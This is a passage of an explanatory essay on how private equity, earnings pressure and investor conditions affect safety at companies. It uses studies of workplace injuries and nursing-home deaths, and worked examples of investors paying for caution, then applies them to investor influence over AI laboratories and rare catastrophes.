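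A Dutch study of 56,000 employees, *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, found no evidence that buyouts harmed their health. But the employees did lose income and jobs, and those in poorer health lost the most. A lower injury rate therefore doesn't mean that workers are better off overall.

The results in nursing homes were much worse. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* that private equity ownership increased deaths among patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, by 11%. Their 2021 draft put the increase at 10%, which implied 20,150 lives lost over twelve years, according to the University of Chicago's summary of it. The homes also employed fewer nurses and complied less well with care standards.

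Nursing homes owned by private equity took healthier patients, so simply comparing death rates would have hidden some of the harm. The economists therefore used how far patients lived from the nursing homes. People tend to choose a nursing home nearby, so living close to one owned by private equity makes a patient more likely to go there, but presumably no sicker. This method measures the effect only on patients whose choice depended on distance, and it would give misleading results if sicker people happened to live closer to such homes.

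Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that most American nursing homes are run for profit, so the researchers could compare private equity with other for-profit owners. An ordinary profit motive therefore can't explain the whole difference. There are signs of a similar problem in hospitals, where private equity ownership raises complications by 25%, according to research cited by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026).

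Shareholders can also affect safety without asking for anything. Companies try hard to avoid missing stock market analysts' profit forecasts, because a miss may cause their share price to fall sharply. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat these forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group is more likely to contain managers who strained to reach the target. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to their article reposted by Metroforensics (2017).

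*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts. Injuries at these companies were also higher when employees produced more or managers cut optional spending, which can include training and supervision. But the study was observational, so pressure to meet forecasts may not have caused the extra injuries. A company may barely reach its forecast because business is unexpectedly busy, and busy workplaces may have more accidents anyway.

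### Why the results point in different directions

The most likely explanation is that owners improve safety when accidents cost them money, and neglect it when other people bear the cost. When a factory worker is injured, the employer can lose working time and have to pay compensation and a fine. Private equity owners also seem to profit from safer workplaces. Cohn and colleagues found that companies where injuries fell more were more likely to later list on the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for such an owner to sell.

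A nursing home saves money immediately when it employs fewer nurses, while patients and their families find it hard to judge the care and the government pays much of the bill. Constantine Yannelis, one of the nursing-home researchers, told Quartz that the "incentive structure is misaligned" because homes have little financial reason to improve care or even to keep patients alive (*Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*). A more determined owner can then make care worse by cutting costs more effectively.

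Cutting training saves money that helps a manager meet this quarter's forecast, but the resulting injuries cost the company money later. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between forecasts and injuries in states where injuries raised compensation costs more, in highly unionised industries, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers in all these settings have a stronger reason to think about injuries before the quarter ends.

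Buyouts may improve safety partly because they free managers from pressure to meet quarterly forecasts. Cohn and colleagues found larger improvements at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders traded often, though they call this explanation speculative. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, and suggests that analysts monitor managers. Analysts may well have both effects, since they watch how a company is run but also set forecasts that managers may cut corners to meet.

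### When money can change a company's choice

Investors who don't control a company can still try to change what is profitable for it. Suppose a start-up needs $100 million for a project that it can carry out either quickly or carefully.

| | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| The project earns | 130 | 112 |
| Ordinary investors want back | 110 | 110 |
| The founder keeps | 20 | 2 |
| What being careful is worth to the founder personally | 0 | 5 |
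| Total benefit to the founder | 20 | 7 |

The founder chooses the fast project because, even after counting a sincere preference for care, it is worth $13 million more to the founder than the careful one. An investor who wants the careful project has to make up that difference.

The investor could refuse to fund the fast project, but this changes nothing if others will fund it in return for a promise of the same $110 million. The refusal works only if the founder then has to promise other investors more than $123 million.

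Alternatively, the investor could offer the $100 million only for the careful project and ask for less than $97 million back. The founder would then keep more than $15 million and would prefer the careful project, because they value being careful at $5 million. The investor would lose at least $3 million and end up at least $13 million worse off than with an ordinary investment.

Investors can also combine the two methods. The founder switches to the careful project when the extra financing cost of the fast project plus the discount for the careful one exceeds $13 million. In general, that sum must exceed the profit the founder gives up by being careful, minus the value the founder places on being careful.

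Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp study a more general version of this problem in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*. In their model, an investor can change companies' behaviour even when ordinary money is plentiful, but only if it is willing to accept a lower return and compares the harm with what would happen if it did not invest. In the example, a founder who valued being careful at $20 million would choose the careful project anyway, so a discount would achieve nothing. Safety-motivated investors who look for founders who share their worries risk giving discounts to founders who would have been careful without them.

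The example also shows why the conditions must be enforceable. Once the founder has the money and owes only $97 million, switching back to the fast project would leave the founder $33 million. The investor must be able to notice and penalise the switch. This is feasible if the condition is a published safety test but very difficult if it is a careful attitude among engineers. The cost also rises with company size. If every figure were a hundred times larger, the gap would be $1.3 billion, so investors can buy an enforceable promise far more cheaply when a company is young.

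*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling shares with voting and concludes that voting is the better way to make companies act responsibly. Both Dimson and colleagues and Heeb and Kölbel note this conclusion. Shareholders who sell can be replaced by buyers who care less, whereas those who vote may change the company's decision, and each of them pays only a small part of the cost.

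Suppose that choosing the careful project costs shareholders $18 million and saves outsiders from $50 million of harm. Someone with 1% of the shares would lose $180,000 if a vote for the careful project passed. That shareholder should vote for it if preventing a dollar of harm to outsiders is worth at least 0.36 cents of their own money to them. Someone with half the shares would lose $9 million, so preventing a dollar of harm would have to be worth at least 18 cents to them.

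Thousands of small shareholders with mild moral concerns might therefore choose more caution than a founder would. Alphabet's shareholders have not done so so far. Even outside the founders' class of shares, most votes went against proposals for reports on AI. Fund managers cast many such votes for their clients, and may not know what those clients would sacrifice for caution, or be willing to make the same sacrifice.

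Many small investors probably expect too much from just choosing the right shares. In *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025) asked ordinary investors and academic experts how much a €10,000 green investment reduces carbon emissions. The typical investor thought it would offset 10% of an average person's emissions. The median expert said 2%, and the experts' most common answer was zero. The survey recorded opinions rather than measuring emissions, but the experts' doubts fit the example, in which refusing to invest changes nothing if others will pay.

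### What carries over to rare catastrophes

None of these studies measures how a company handles a risk that could kill millions of people, and researchers could hardly measure this directly with statistics. Suppose ten AI laboratories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and careful investors halve this chance at five of them. After 20 years there would still be an 86% chance that none of the ten had caused one. The data would almost certainly not show the investors' effect, even though it would be very valuable.

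Researchers would have to measure precautions instead, such as whether a laboratory finishes its safety tests before it releases a model. Precautions are easier to count, but they may have little to do with the worst dangers. A factory can prevent cuts and falls without making the aircraft it builds any safer, so even the good results on workplace injuries are weak evidence about disasters that hurt people outside the company.

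Heeb and Kölbel's experiment probably applies best to requests like the ones it tested. An investor has a reasonable chance of success if it asks an AI company for something specific, cheap and easy to check, and can take something away if the company refuses. Publishing safety test results could meet the conditions for the request, but a long pause in training would be too expensive.

The studies of physical harm are less encouraging. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be neither shareholders nor customers of the company that caused it, and a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. Investors who care only about returns therefore have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, even though it could destroy their investment. In this respect an AI laboratory looks more like a nursing home than a factory, and closer control by such investors could make it less careful.

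Better evidence is possible for more ordinary AI risks. An index provider could write to a few hundred randomly chosen companies that use AI, ask them to let outsiders test their systems, and compare them with companies that got no letter. There are too few leading AI developers to run the same experiment on them, and their managers talk to one another, so a request to one developer could easily affect what the others do.
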